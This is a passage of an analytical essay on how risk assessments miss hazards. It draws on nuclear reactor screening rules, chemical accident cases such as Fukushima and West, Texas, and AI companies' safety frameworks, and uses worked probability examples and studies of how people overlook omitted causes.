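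The reviewers still wanted the NRC to use event trees and fault trees more widely, because the trees show how accidents develop even when nobody has good data. In such cases, they wrote, analysts should state the limits of their knowledge "without pressure to quantify" what they can't quantify. One member, Frank von Hippel, also questioned whether the method could ever give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the upper limit set by operating experience. If reactors have run for a combined 1,000 years without a melt, for example, nobody can tell from that record whether the rate is one in 10,000 years or one in a million. That estimate has to come from the analysis, whose completeness is in question.

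### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turn this kind of doubt into a formula. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the answer is really the probability on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. The argument may rest on a false theory, a poor model or a mistake in the arithmetic. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

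P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

The first term is the expert's estimate multiplied by the chance that the argument holds. The second is the risk if the argument fails, multiplied by the chance that it fails. Suppose an expert puts a disaster at one in a billion. The argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the risk is 1 in 1,000. Then

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001.

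The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the expert's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the expert's argument is flawed. Refining the expert's estimate to one in a trillion would therefore change almost nothing, while halving the chance of a flaw would roughly halve the risk. The expert should spend the next month having the argument checked.

A second argument for the same conclusion helps even more if it is independent. Both arguments would then be flawed only one time in a million, and the risk would fall to about two in a billion. But if one in ten of the flaws in the first argument also affected the second, the risk would be about one in ten million, roughly fifty times higher.

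Ord and colleagues apply their reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and conclude that its risks are larger than the official estimates. The official argument can't justify such low estimates by itself, but that doesn't mean the collider is dangerous.

The result depends heavily on how likely the disaster is if the argument is flawed, which is the hardest figure to defend. A flaw only returns people to the estimate they would have made without the argument. If that estimate were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the result in the first example would be 2 in a billion, which is close to the expert's own figure.

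Hazard lists don't need such extreme numbers for the effect to matter. Suppose the analysts in the worked event tree see a 1 in 10 chance that they have overlooked an initiating event like the one described there. The same formula works for yearly frequencies:

(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.0011) = 0.0002.

Their estimate should double from one accident in 10,000 years to one in 5,000, even though they think the list is probably complete.

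In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years and gives unforeseen risks from human activity their own entry, at about 1 in 30. That is the same as his figure for engineered pandemics and far above the 1 in 1,000 he gives nuclear war. He intends these figures to show only the order of magnitude. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises the concern that readers could anchor on them too strongly. That danger is greatest for the unforeseen risks, because nobody can look up evidence about a hazard that has not been described. But leaving the entry out would have treated those risks as zero, which is harder to defend.

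### Allowances in AI safety frameworks

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer accuse AI companies of giving unlisted hazards a value of zero. They published the paper through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI, but they speak only for themselves. They reviewed five companies' frameworks dated December 2023 to March 2025. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since revised theirs, so some of the detailed criticisms may be out of date.

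They compare AI development to walking through a minefield. A company should avoid the mines it can detect, get better at detecting them, and have a way to avoid the ones it can't detect yet. They think most frameworks attempt the first, some vaguely address the second, and the third is largely missing. They want each company to estimate the chance that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous capability, along with the total risk it is creating and how much risk it will accept.

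Their clearest example is persuasion. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the capability well enough. In the same policy, it promised a "compelling case" that no threat model outside its evaluations carried a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues answer that a company could justify the omission by showing that the risk is below some stated level. Not understanding the risk doesn't justify omitting it, because a poorly understood risk may be large. In the NRC's terms, persuasion was a known omission without a bounding analysis.

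A few "tripwires" may not be enough to cover many harms. Google DeepMind defined its thresholds by looking for the minimal set of capabilities that a model needs to cause a given harm, but there may be no such set. Collman and colleagues suggest that a model could enable engineered pathogens through deep practical knowledge of biology, an exceptional ability to learn new skills, or excellent planning and delegation. A company that tested only for the first capability could miss the other two routes to a hazard already on its list.

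Collman and colleagues' demand for numbers conflicts with the advice of Lewis's group, which did not want analysts to feel pressure to quantify the unquantifiable. Collman's group replies that even a guess is useful, because others can then criticise it. This is convincing for known omissions such as persuasion, where critics can argue about particular assumptions. But two experts who guess 1 per cent and 20 per cent for hazards that nobody has described may have nothing specific to argue about. Statistical methods can sometimes estimate how many items a search has missed, but not how much harm those items would do.

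Another response is to keep searching for unlisted hazards. In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), Campos and co-authors propose that developers identify risks through published research, risk modelling and open-ended red-teaming, in which people probe a system for harmful behaviour without limiting themselves to a list of harms. They may therefore find a harm that no category describes. OpenAI's 2023 framework also included a search for unknown categories of risk. Collman and colleagues welcome that but point out that tracking new categories "as they emerge" doesn't protect anyone from the first occurrence. People therefore still need other protection from the hazards that a search misses.

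Taxonomies can make developers less likely to look for hazards outside them. Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend taxonomies but warn that they can seem complete when they aren't. Once every row of a table is filled in, an assessor has a reason to stop looking and a manager has little reason to ask for more. A longer taxonomy could make this worse. If a company doubles its list from 20 hazards to 40 and then drops a general safeguard because the list now looks complete, its users may end up less safe. One precaution is to publish each list with its known omissions and the date of the last open-ended search for hazards.

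### Whether an allowance can guide a decision

The main objection is that an allowance for the unknown doesn't help anyone decide what to do. A developer that learns its model may help with biological weapons can train the model to refuse such requests, but if it learns that there is a 3 per cent chance of some unforeseen catastrophe, it has nothing to fix. The allowance could also justify any degree of caution, because a regulator could raise it from 3 to 30 per cent, or a developer could reduce it to nearly zero, without new evidence.

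Very high stakes make this worse. *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post from the blog Reflective Altruism, examines what it calls the "nontrivial probability gambit", the argument that even a 1 per cent chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, however credible the case for low stakes is. If people accept this argument for every new technology, good evidence of safety hardly affects their decisions.

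Supporters of allowances can reply that unknown hazards justify general protections, such as monitoring and reversible deployment, even if they can't justify specific ones. Suppose an unforeseen fault in a model harms 100 people a day until somebody notices it. If users' complaints would reveal it after 90 days and monitoring would reveal it after three, monitoring prevents about 97 per cent of the harm, whatever the fault is. Similarly, a developer that releases a model to a small group first, and keeps the ability to withdraw it, can respond to a problem that was on nobody's list.

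This also partly answers the complaint about arbitrary numbers. If two ways of releasing a model cost the same and carry the same listed risks, but the developer can reverse only one of them, any allowance for unlisted risks favours the reversible one, whether it is 3 or 30 per cent. The size of the allowance matters when protection is expensive, for instance if monitoring would add a fifth to the cost of running a model. It matters most when the choice is whether to build the model at all, and in that case much of the complaint still stands. Holding back can also have unforeseen effects, for instance if customers keep using an older model with weaker safeguards, so the allowance has to cover both options.

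General protections have gaps too. Monitoring works only if the harm shows up in what the developer observes, and a slow loss of public trust may not appear in a company's logs. Withdrawing a model comes too late if the harm is immediate and permanent. It isn't possible once the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model.

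## What screening left out in nuclear power and chemical plants

Part of the disagreement over hazard lists is about how often screening rules have removed hazards that later caused serious accidents. If this has hardly ever happened, critics of strict criteria have little to worry about. Nuclear and chemical safety are good places to check because regulators wrote their rules down and governments investigated the accidents that followed.

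### How reactor analysts screen external hazards

EPRI's *Screening and Prioritization of External Hazards*, a guide for nuclear plants, starts from a catalogue of about 68 hazards from outside a plant's own systems. Roughly 50 are natural, 12 are man-made and six fit neither group. Analysts add anything peculiar to their site, then remove a hazard without any calculation if one of these conditions holds:

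- It can't occur at the site, such as a tsunami in the middle of a continent.
- It develops so slowly that staff will almost certainly have time to protect the plant.
- Its worst credible form is no worse than another hazard that the plant can already withstand.
- Even its worst credible form can't damage the equipment needed for a safe shutdown.

According to Idaho National Laboratory's *External Events Analyses*, a set of training slides, analysts screened out most high-wind, flood and other external hazards on qualitative grounds.

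Hazards that remain after this stage are subject to numerical tests. NRC's *RG 1.200, Rev. 3*, the regulator's guide to acceptable probabilistic risk assessments, gives three grounds for removing a hazard, which also appear in the joint standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society (ASME/ANS). The first is that the hazard meets the criteria in the Standard Review Plan, the manual NRC staff use to review licence applications. The second is that a conservative analysis shows that the design-basis event, the flood or storm the plant was designed to withstand, occurs less than once in 100,000 years and would damage the reactor core less than 1 time in 10. The third is that a conservative analysis shows that the hazard damages the core less than once in a million years. The second and third set the same limit on the yearly frequency of core damage, since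 0.00001 × 0.1 = 0.000001.

The NRC's documents conflict over whether a hazard can be removed because it satisfies the Standard Review Plan. Drouin and colleagues reject this reason because a calculation might still show that the hazard exceeds the numerical limit. The NRC's later guide kept it as a reason for removal.

Drouin and colleagues also warn against judging a hazard only by its most extreme form. Analysts might show that the largest flood a plant's river could produce is too rare to matter, but they can't remove floods from the list if a once-in-100-years flood could still reach a low doorway. EPRI also recommends a lower cut-off for "cliff-edge" hazards, which do little harm up to some point and a great deal beyond it. For example, water that stays below a sea wall causes no damage, but a few more centimetres could flood the whole site.

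The numerical cut-offs have a weaker basis than their precision suggests. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) surveyed practice in six countries and several international bodies. It found that many documents give cut-offs without explaining them, and that hardly any account for uncertainty in the screening step. Suppose analysts are 90 per cent sure that a hazard damages the core once in 10 million years, but see a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is once in 50,000 years. With a cut-off of once in a million years, they would drop the hazard if they used their median estimate, which is once in 10 million years, but keep it if they used their mean estimate, which is about once in 480,000 years.

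ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024) explicitly excludes accidents caused by deliberate acts such as sabotage and terrorism, however likely they are, so these hazards never reach the screening tests. US regulators handle security under separate rules, but a plant's risk estimate does not include the risk of an attack.

### When the cut-off exceeds the plant's whole estimated risk

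The limit of once in a million years made sense for older reactors, because a hazard at that limit accounted for 1 per cent of the NRC's guideline for total core damage, which is once in 10,000 years. Operators can more easily justify changes to a plant if its total is below the guideline.

Newer designs have much lower estimates. Suppose a plant's analysts calculate that its core will suffer damage once in 10 million years, and that they have removed twenty external hazards, each just under the old cut-off. The removed hazards could together cause core damage at a rate of

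20 × 0.000001 = 0.00002 a year,

or once in 50,000 years. That is 200 times the plant's published estimate. The factor of 200 is an upper limit, since most of the twenty would probably be well below the cut-off. But even if each contributed only one accident in 100 million years, together they would still come to twice the estimate.

US guidance forbids this result in two ways. The NRC tells analysts to lower the cut-off for new designs whose risk from internal events is below once in a million years. Drouin and colleagues also limit the total risk that analysts can remove. In their example, each removed accident sequence must contribute less than 1 per cent of the final estimate, and all of them together less than 5 per cent, with the combined limit taking precedence. Without the combined limit, an analyst could divide one large risk into many small ones and remove them all. At the plant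 above, that limit would let analysts remove the twenty hazards only if they averaged no more than one accident each in four billion years.

Nobody has observations that cover such periods. Engineers at the reactor maker Westinghouse complained about this in July 2026 at PSAM 18, a conference on probabilistic safety assessment in Pittsburgh. *Screening of Other External Hazards in Generation III+ and Generation IV* (Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's AP1000 reactor as its example. The reactor's estimated core damage frequency from internal events is once in 2.5 million years, so the old cut-off of once in a million years is two and a half times as large. The paper takes the adjusted cut-off to be once in 100 million years and applies it to three hazards.

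| Hazard | Rough estimate | Old cut-off (once in a million years) | Adjusted cut-off (once in 100 million years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar flare that disables the power grid | Core damage at most about once in 50 million years | Removed | Stays |
| Meteorite | Damaging strike once in 16 million years | Removed | Stays |
| Super-eruption at Yellowstone | Eruption once in 730,000 years | Stays, unless distance rules it out | Stays, unless distance rules it out |

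The solar flare estimate rests on limited evidence. In 400 years of observation, nobody has recorded sunspots large enough to produce a flare beyond the observed maximum. Fiely and colleagues use a standard statistical rule for events that have never happened, which counts half an event over the period. This gives a rate of 0.5 ÷ 400, or once in 800 years. The estimated rate depends as much on how long people have been looking as on the sun. Refining it would require a physical theory of flares.

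They complain that analysts must do more work to screen out the same meteorite strike at the safer plant. They want the industry to ease the adjusted cut-off, and suggest three ways to do so. Analysts could compare each hazard with the plant's risk from all hazards, instead of its risk from internal events alone. Analysts could also stop refining estimates for events so violent that no design would survive. Or they could screen out events that would devastate a continent or the planet, since a damaged reactor would then add almost nothing to the harm.

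The last proposal resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion, because it asks what the technology adds to a disaster that would happen anyway. It works for a meteorite several kilometres across, but by Fiely and colleagues' own figures, the total without these giant meteorites is still more than five times the adjusted cut-off. About half of their meteorite estimate comes from objects 25 to 50 metres across, which would wreck an area around the plant but leave most of the country intact. Comparing the meteorite risk with the risk from all hazards would raise the cut-off only to once in 50 million years, and meteorite strikes would still be too frequent to screen out.

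Westinghouse has an interest in cheaper screening, but its engineers have a fair point that months of work on meteorites are unlikely to make a reactor safer. Fire analysts already use a compromise that deals with much of the problem. When they remove a room from detailed study on numerical grounds, the NRC requires them to keep a rough, pessimistic estimate of its risk in the plant's total. They also have to reconsider every room when they analyse fires that spread. However, rooms removed on qualitative grounds add nothing to the total.

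### Browns Ferry, 1975

On 22 March 1975, a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama held a candle near a gap in a wall to check for air leaks. The flame ignited the polyurethane foam that sealed the gap around electrical cables. The fire burned for about seven hours, damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor. Operators kept that reactor's core covered with water using pumps that the designers had not intended for emergencies. The NRC's special review group described these events in *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (1976).

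The plant's designers had considered fire, installing extinguishing equipment and trying to separate the cables of back-up systems from those of the systems they backed up. But they underestimated how much a single fire could disable. Cables for supposedly independent systems ran close enough together to burn in the same fire. The shared power supply in the earlier event tree example had a similar effect.

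Risk analysts at the time screened out fire, even though a fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant while the Reactor Safety Study was under way. Later studies supported the doubts of Lewis's review group. In the 1990s the NRC had every US plant examine its risk from fires, earthquakes and other hazards. Its 2002 summary reported that at some plants the risk from fire or earthquakes approached or exceeded the risk from internal events. The pattern persists in new designs. In Fiely and colleagues' figures for the AP1000, fire accounts for about a third of all core damage risk, almost twice the share from internal events.

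The Browns Ferry fire is therefore evidence against the judgement that fire was negligible. It is not evidence against a numerical cut-off, because a careful analyst who applied today's limit of once in a million years would have kept fire on the list at most plants.

### Blayais, 1999

On the evening of 27 December 1999, a storm drove water from the Gironde estuary over the dykes of the Blayais plant in south-west France, flooding underground rooms in two of the four reactor units. One unit lost half of its essential service water pumps, which carry heat away from safety equipment, and both units lost pumps they would have needed after a major coolant leak. The remaining equipment kept the reactors safe. The French nuclear safety institute, then called IPSN, published its account of the flood in January 2000.

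Flooding was on the plant's list, and the operator, EDF, had built dykes against a calculated flood level. The calculation combined a high tide with a storm surge but left out the waves that a strong wind would raise on top of them in the estuary. Analysts had considered each hazard but missed the combination. EDF had also concluded before the storm that the dykes were too low, but had postponed raising them.

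Analysts can still make the first of these mistakes. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) note in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)* that the industry analyses earthquakes, wind and floods separately and may miss effects that occur only when they combine. Under current screening guidance, analysts should consider combinations, but 68 hazards form 2,278 pairs, and an analyst who has removed a hazard has less reason to consider it alongside others. For example, an analyst might remove wind because it is harmless to a concrete building, before anyone has considered how it affects the water.

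The postponed dyke work was a different kind of failure, because EDF already knew about the problem and a better hazard list would not have helped. After the flood, French authorities had EDF review flood protection at its other plants, and a 2013 national guide set out combinations that operators must consider.

### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut the Fukushima Daiichi plant off from the power grid. Less than an hour later a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, where the ground around the first four reactors was 10 metres above sea level. The flood disabled most of the emergency generators and the equipment that distributed their power, and three reactor cores melted.

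According to the Nuclear Energy Agency, the combination of hazards "far exceeded the expectations" of both the operator, TEPCO, and the regulator. That is true of the official design level, which TEPCO first set at a tsunami of about 3 metres and later raised to about 6. But in 2008 TEPCO's own engineers made a trial calculation, based on an earthquake that a government research body considered possible off that coast, and got a wave of up to 15.7 metres. TEPCO asked a civil engineering society to study the method further and built no new defences in the meantime. In 2012 the investigation commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded that the accident was man-made and that the operator and regulators could have foreseen and prevented it.

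TEPCO had thus considered the tsunami hazard but underestimated it. Nobody had removed it with a frequency cut-off, but TEPCO's doubts about whether the larger earthquake was realistic had much the same effect. A company that demands strong evidence before it accepts bad news can keep a hazard on its list and still prepare only for a mild version of it.

The loss of all power is a clearer case of screening. A 1990 guide from Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission told designers that they need not consider a long blackout, because workers could be expected to restore the power lines or the emergency supply. At Fukushima, the tsunami made that impossible for days, because the flood that caused the blackout also covered the site with debris and destroyed the equipment that workers would have had to repair. Drouin and colleagues warn analysts not to exclude an accident in advance because operators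 might recover from it, but to estimate how likely the recovery is.

The rule on blackouts also did harm that a better tsunami estimate might not have prevented. A plant with several days of protected battery power, or portable generators on high ground, could have coped with a blackout from any cause. By screening out blackouts, the rule removed a reason to prepare for every hazard that could cause one, including those nobody had thought of.

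### Reactive chemicals and the instability rating

US chemical regulators have instead relied largely on lists of chemicals. Since 1992 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has required companies to analyse and control the hazards of certain processes, mainly those that use large quantities of flammable materials or of 137 listed chemicals. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a similar programme, with its own list, to protect people outside the plant. A chemical on neither list can fall outside both programmes even if it could destroy the building.

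The US Chemical Safety Board, an independent agency that investigates accidents, studied reactive accidents in *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002). In these accidents, chemicals react out of control, for instance when a batch overheats or somebody mixes two incompatible substances. The Board searched about 40 sources and found 167 serious accidents between January 1980 and June 2001. Of these, 48 killed 108 people in total, or about five a year. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that the OSHA and EPA programmes did not cover.

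OSHA chose its reactive chemicals using an instability rating from the National Fire Protection Association, which runs from 0 for substances that are normally stable to 4 for those that can readily explode. It listed 38 chemicals because they were rated 3 or 4. Only about 10 per cent of the accidents in the Board's study involved chemicals with those ratings, while about 60 per cent involved chemicals rated 0 or not rated.

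The rating was designed to tell firefighters how a substance may behave by itself in an emergency, but most reactive accidents depend on what a chemical touches, how hot it gets and how much of it there is. Household bleach, for example, is fairly stable in its bottle but gives off toxic chlorine gas when mixed with an acidic cleaner. A rating of single substances cannot properly rank that danger. The Association had also rated only 325 chemicals in the publication that OSHA used, a tiny fraction of those that industry handles.

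The rating OSHA chose was convenient because it already existed, it was a number, and a company could check it in a minute. OpenAI's "measurable" criterion has similar advantages, but they can mislead. The chemical list shows that a regulator can precisely measure a property that has little to do with most of the accidents.

The Board found that around 90 per cent of the accidents it analysed involved reactions already described in the published literature, but the list did not require individual companies to look them up.

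The share of accidents involving unlisted chemicals exaggerates the list's weakness because it doesn't account for how many sites use each kind of chemical. Suppose 1,000 sites use listed chemicals and have four accidents a year, while 20,000 sites use unlisted ones and have five. Most accidents then involve unlisted chemicals, although a site with listed chemicals is 16 times as likely to have one. Listed chemicals may also cause fewer accidents because the law makes companies manage them carefully. The Board's study can't separate these effects, and it relied on incomplete records. But these effects can't easily explain why such a small share of the accidents involved chemicals with high ratings, and the accidents, involving both listed and unlisted chemicals, killed 108 people.

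The Board recommended that OSHA base its coverage on the conditions of each process as well as on individual chemicals. In 2003, New Jersey similarly extended its own accident-prevention law to reactive mixtures, with the heat a reaction releases as one of the tests for coverage, so companies there have to examine how their chemicals react together. Federal coverage remained tied to OSHA's original list.

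### West, Texas, 2013

On 17 April 2013, a fire at the West Fertilizer Company in the town of West, Texas, caused about 30 tons of ammonium nitrate to explode. The blast killed 15 people, 12 of them emergency responders, injured more than 260, and damaged a school and a nursing home. Ammonium nitrate was on neither the OSHA list nor the EPA list. The company had filed a plan with the EPA, but the plan dealt with ammonia gas, a listed chemical that the company also stored.

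The hazard was already known, since ammonium nitrate had killed more than 500 people in Texas City in 1947. It was also partly regulated, because a separate OSHA standard for explosives set rules for storing it. In its final report, in 2016, the Chemical Safety Board criticised that standard as unclear and out of date. The standard permitted wooden storage bins, and the bins at West were made of wood. Ammonium nitrate was therefore covered by an older rule that required much less than a full analysis, and an inspector who checked only whether some regulation mentioned it would not have noticed that it was missing from the lists that required one.

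The cause of the fire is still disputed. In 2016 the federal agency that investigates arson and explosives concluded that it was set deliberately, while the Board did not settle on a cause. If it was arson, an analysis that left out deliberate acts, as the reactor standard does, would have missed the initiating event. Analysts could still have found the danger by considering what any fire would do to a wooden building full of ammonium nitrate, and the remedy would have been the same whether the fire was deliberate or accidental.

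Changes since then have been uneven. Texas passed a law in 2015 requiring operators to keep ammonium nitrate away from combustible material and to let fire marshals inspect it. The National Fire Protection Association tightened its model code for storage. OSHA asked for public comments on reactive hazards and ammonium nitrate in late 2013 and discussed wider coverage of reactive chemicals again in 2022, but had not changed its list by the end of 2024. The EPA revised its programme in 2024 without adding ammonium nitrate. A Department of Homeland Security programme covered the chemical as a security risk until Congress let the programme lapse in 2023, but West Fertilizer had not reported its stock to the department.

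### What the accidents can prove

These cases show that screening can remove hazards that matter, but not how often it does. Investigators write reports about accidents, not about correct exclusions, such as removing avalanches from a desert plant's list, which far outnumber the mistakes. Investigators also know the outcome when they review a decision. TEPCO's calculation of 15.7 metres looks decisive now, but judging the company fairly would require knowing how many other alarming calculations engineers have made about events that never happened.

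The lack of accidents from most screened-out hazards is also weak evidence that the screening was right. If 60 nuclear sites each removed 50 hazards, all estimated to be just under the limit of once in a million years, and the estimates were correct, the 3,000 removed hazards would cause at most 0.003 accidents a year, or 0.12 in 40 years. If every hazard were really ten times as frequent as estimated, the expected number over 40 years would be 1.2, and there would still be a 30 per cent chance of no accident in that time.

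The nuclear cases offer little evidence that a properly applied numerical cut-off screens out whole classes of serious accident. Engineers at Browns Ferry and Blayais had listed the hazard but misjudged its effects, as TEPCO did with the tsunami at Fukushima. Stricter or looser entry criteria would have made little difference in these cases, but better analysis of combinations and shared weaknesses could have helped. The Japanese rule on blackouts is the exception, because designers who followed it correctly would still have been unprepared.

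OSHA's instability rating is the critics' strongest evidence, because companies could apply it exactly as written and still leave out bleach and acid, or any other pair of chemicals that is dangerous only when mixed. Chemical accidents are also common enough to reveal such a flaw. The Board counted 167 of them, while a reactor analyst checking a limit of once in a million years has almost no accidents to go on.

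## How many hazards trained teams miss

Teams also overlook hazards before they apply any screening rule, and a few researchers have tried to count how many. To do this, they need to compare the team's list with a second list, which has gaps too.

In *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, the Danish risk analyst J. R. Taylor (1981), of Risø National Laboratory, wrote that analysts should know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not yet investigated. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, gave two definitions of completeness. One is the share of potential sources of risk that an analysis finds, and the other is the share of the actual risk, measured as expected loss.

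The share of hazards a team lists can differ greatly from the share of risk those hazards account for. In the worked event tree, the analysts listed one of two initiating events, so their list was 50 per cent complete by number. But the event they missed caused 0.001 of the 0.0011 accidents a year, so the list covered only 9 per cent of the risk. Researchers usually find it easier to count hazards than to measure expected loss, and a team that finds 90 per cent of the hazards may still have missed most of the risk.

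### The car that would not start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice that part of a fault tree is missing. They showed college students a tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". Some students saw a tree with three of the named branches removed. Each student estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch shown. The researchers warned students in the instructions that the named branches probably did not cover every possibility.

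A student who allowed fully for the missing branches would have moved those branches' whole share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reprints the results, along with those of professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience. The correct share for each group comes from similar people who saw the full tree (93 students and 13 mechanics). The last column is a further calculation from the paper's figures. It gives the share that "all other problems" would have received if people had forgotten the missing branches entirely and scaled up the rest to total 100.

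| Who saw the pruned tree | Branches removed | Share given to "all other problems" | Correct share | Share if they forgot the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, other engine problems | 22.7% | 61.1% | 16.7% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% | 9.7% |

The 29 students responded almost exactly as if starting, ignition and mischief problems did not exist. They attributed 43.2 per cent of the failures to the battery, compared with 26.4 per cent on the full tree, and 30.9 per cent to the fuel system, compared with 19.3 per cent.

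The mechanics went about a third of the way from forgetting the missing branches to allowing for them fully, while students who saw the same pruned tree went about 4 per cent of the way. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, which understates how much better the mechanics did. The comparison is rough because there were so few mechanics, but a later experiment had a similar result. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust completely for what was missing.

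A second study by Fischhoff and his co-workers gave the same result. People who saw a pruned tree also judged the car less likely overall to fail to start. A short list can therefore lower a reader's estimate of the total danger, which supports Koessler and Schuett's warning that a taxonomy may seem complete when it isn't.

However, the "correct" shares are only other people's guesses. Nobody checked them against garage records, and the two groups who saw the full tree disagreed. Mechanics attributed 24.8 per cent of failures to the ignition system, while students attributed 14.4 per cent. Naming a branch may also lead people to give it too large a share, in which case the full tree exaggerated the six named causes and understated "all other problems". Even so, people gave the same failures very different shares depending on which version of the tree they saw, so at least one of those answers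 must be wrong.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, name three possible explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Each would call for a different remedy. If unlisted causes don't come to mind, reviewers should write down their own before they see the official list. If the labels are ambiguous, so that a reader counts a faulty starter motor under "battery", the list needs definitions. If readers trust the tree's authors to have included everything important, those authors should state what they left out.

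### Which hazards come to mind

The car experiment tested people who read a list, but people who write one also depend on what they can remember or imagine. Slovic and colleagues describe how this distorts judgements about danger. Students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how often 41 causes of death occur in the United States. They judged accidents to be as deadly as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many people. They also thought homicide killed about as many people as stroke, although stroke killed about 11 times as many. The causes they overestimated were dramatic, while those they underestimated, such as diabetes and emphysema, tended to kill one person at a time and were common in non-fatal form.

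Two newspapers on opposite coasts showed the same bias. They carried about three times as many articles on homicides as on deaths from disease, even though diseases killed almost 100 times as many people. Slovic and colleagues do not conclude that the newspapers caused the misjudgements, since public opinion also influences what editors print.

These volunteers were not safety engineers, and they were ranking known causes of death, not searching for unknown ones. But their errors are in the direction we would expect from Kuhlemann's idea of "unsexy" risks. The errors are also some evidence for the assumption in the earlier example that a screening panel judges slow, diffuse hazards less accurately than sudden ones.

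Slovic and colleagues list six ways in which experts' technical assessments have gone wrong, and several would be hard to catch by examining parts one at a time. The designers of the DC-10 airliner did not realise that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Analysts counted accidents to coal miners among the harms of coal power long before they discovered that acid rain was damaging lakes and forests. Dams and levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on the flood plain, so the average yearly loss increased.

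A team also cannot tell from its own confidence how much it has missed. In 1976 two researchers asked seven internationally known geotechnical engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that should have had a 50 per cent chance of containing the answer, but none of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly, and independently of one another, all seven ranges would miss the answer once in 128 attempts on average.

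### Two contractors and one requirement

*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) compares the hazard lists of professional teams at two companies competing to supply equipment for a mobile land platform in a British defence purchase. Both teams worked from the same user requirement and under the same safety standard. An independent safety auditor matched the two lists halfway through the competitive phase, and a different auditor repeated the exercise at the end without seeing the earlier results.

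| | Halfway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards listed by Contractor 1 | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards listed by Contractor 2 | 33 | 41 |
| Hazards on both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Hazards on at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Missing from Contractor 1's list | 11 (20%) | 6 (13%) |
| Missing from Contractor 2's list | 23 (41%) | 5 (11%) |

At the halfway stage, only 39 per cent of the combined hazards appeared on both lists. The figures for that stage leave out some optional enhancements that the project later abandoned.

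Differences in effort can hardly explain this. The contractors spent 344 and 350 hours on the tasks most closely related to hazard identification, and both used HAZOP with checklists and their experience of similar projects. A Ministry of Defence assessor judged both teams' leading safety engineers to be at least competent practitioners.

The missing hazards were ordinary. Only Contractor 1 listed excessive vibration, and only Contractor 2 listed inadequate ventilation. Some of the other gaps were not oversights, because the contractors had designed different products and a hazard of one design might not exist in the other. The Ministry still used the comparison to tell the winning contractor about some of its potential omissions.

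By the end, each list lacked only 11 to 13 per cent of the combined hazards. Caseley and colleagues think the teams' work had probably matured. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) reports a similar trend at Indonesian oil and gas facilities, where teams identified safeguards more fully when they revisited earlier HAZOP studies. But the British improvement is partly an effect of shorter lists. The combined total fell from 56 hazards to 46, so at least ten entries disappeared, perhaps because the design changed, somebody merged them with others or a contractor decided they didn't matter. Two lists can agree more closely when each drops hazards the other lacks. The auditors may also have differed in how generously they matched entries.

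Matching entries between hazard lists is difficult because they differ in breadth and wording. Contractor 2 listed "human error", while Contractor 1 had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate electronic manuals. An auditor who accepts the broad entry as covering all three finds no gap, but one who wants each problem named could say that Contractor 2 missed two hazards or even all three. One contractor wrote of "exposure to excessive noise" and the other of a "high audible noise level". The latter could include the danger that noise reveals a unit's position to the enemy, which is a different hazard from damage to an operator's hearing.

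The miss rate of 11 to 13 per cent is a minimum, because it leaves out hazards that neither company listed. Caseley and colleagues estimate from the overlap between the lists that each company found about 85 to 87 per cent of all the hazards, but this assumes that the companies searched independently. Both used HAZOP and worked to the same standard, so they probably missed some of the same hazards.

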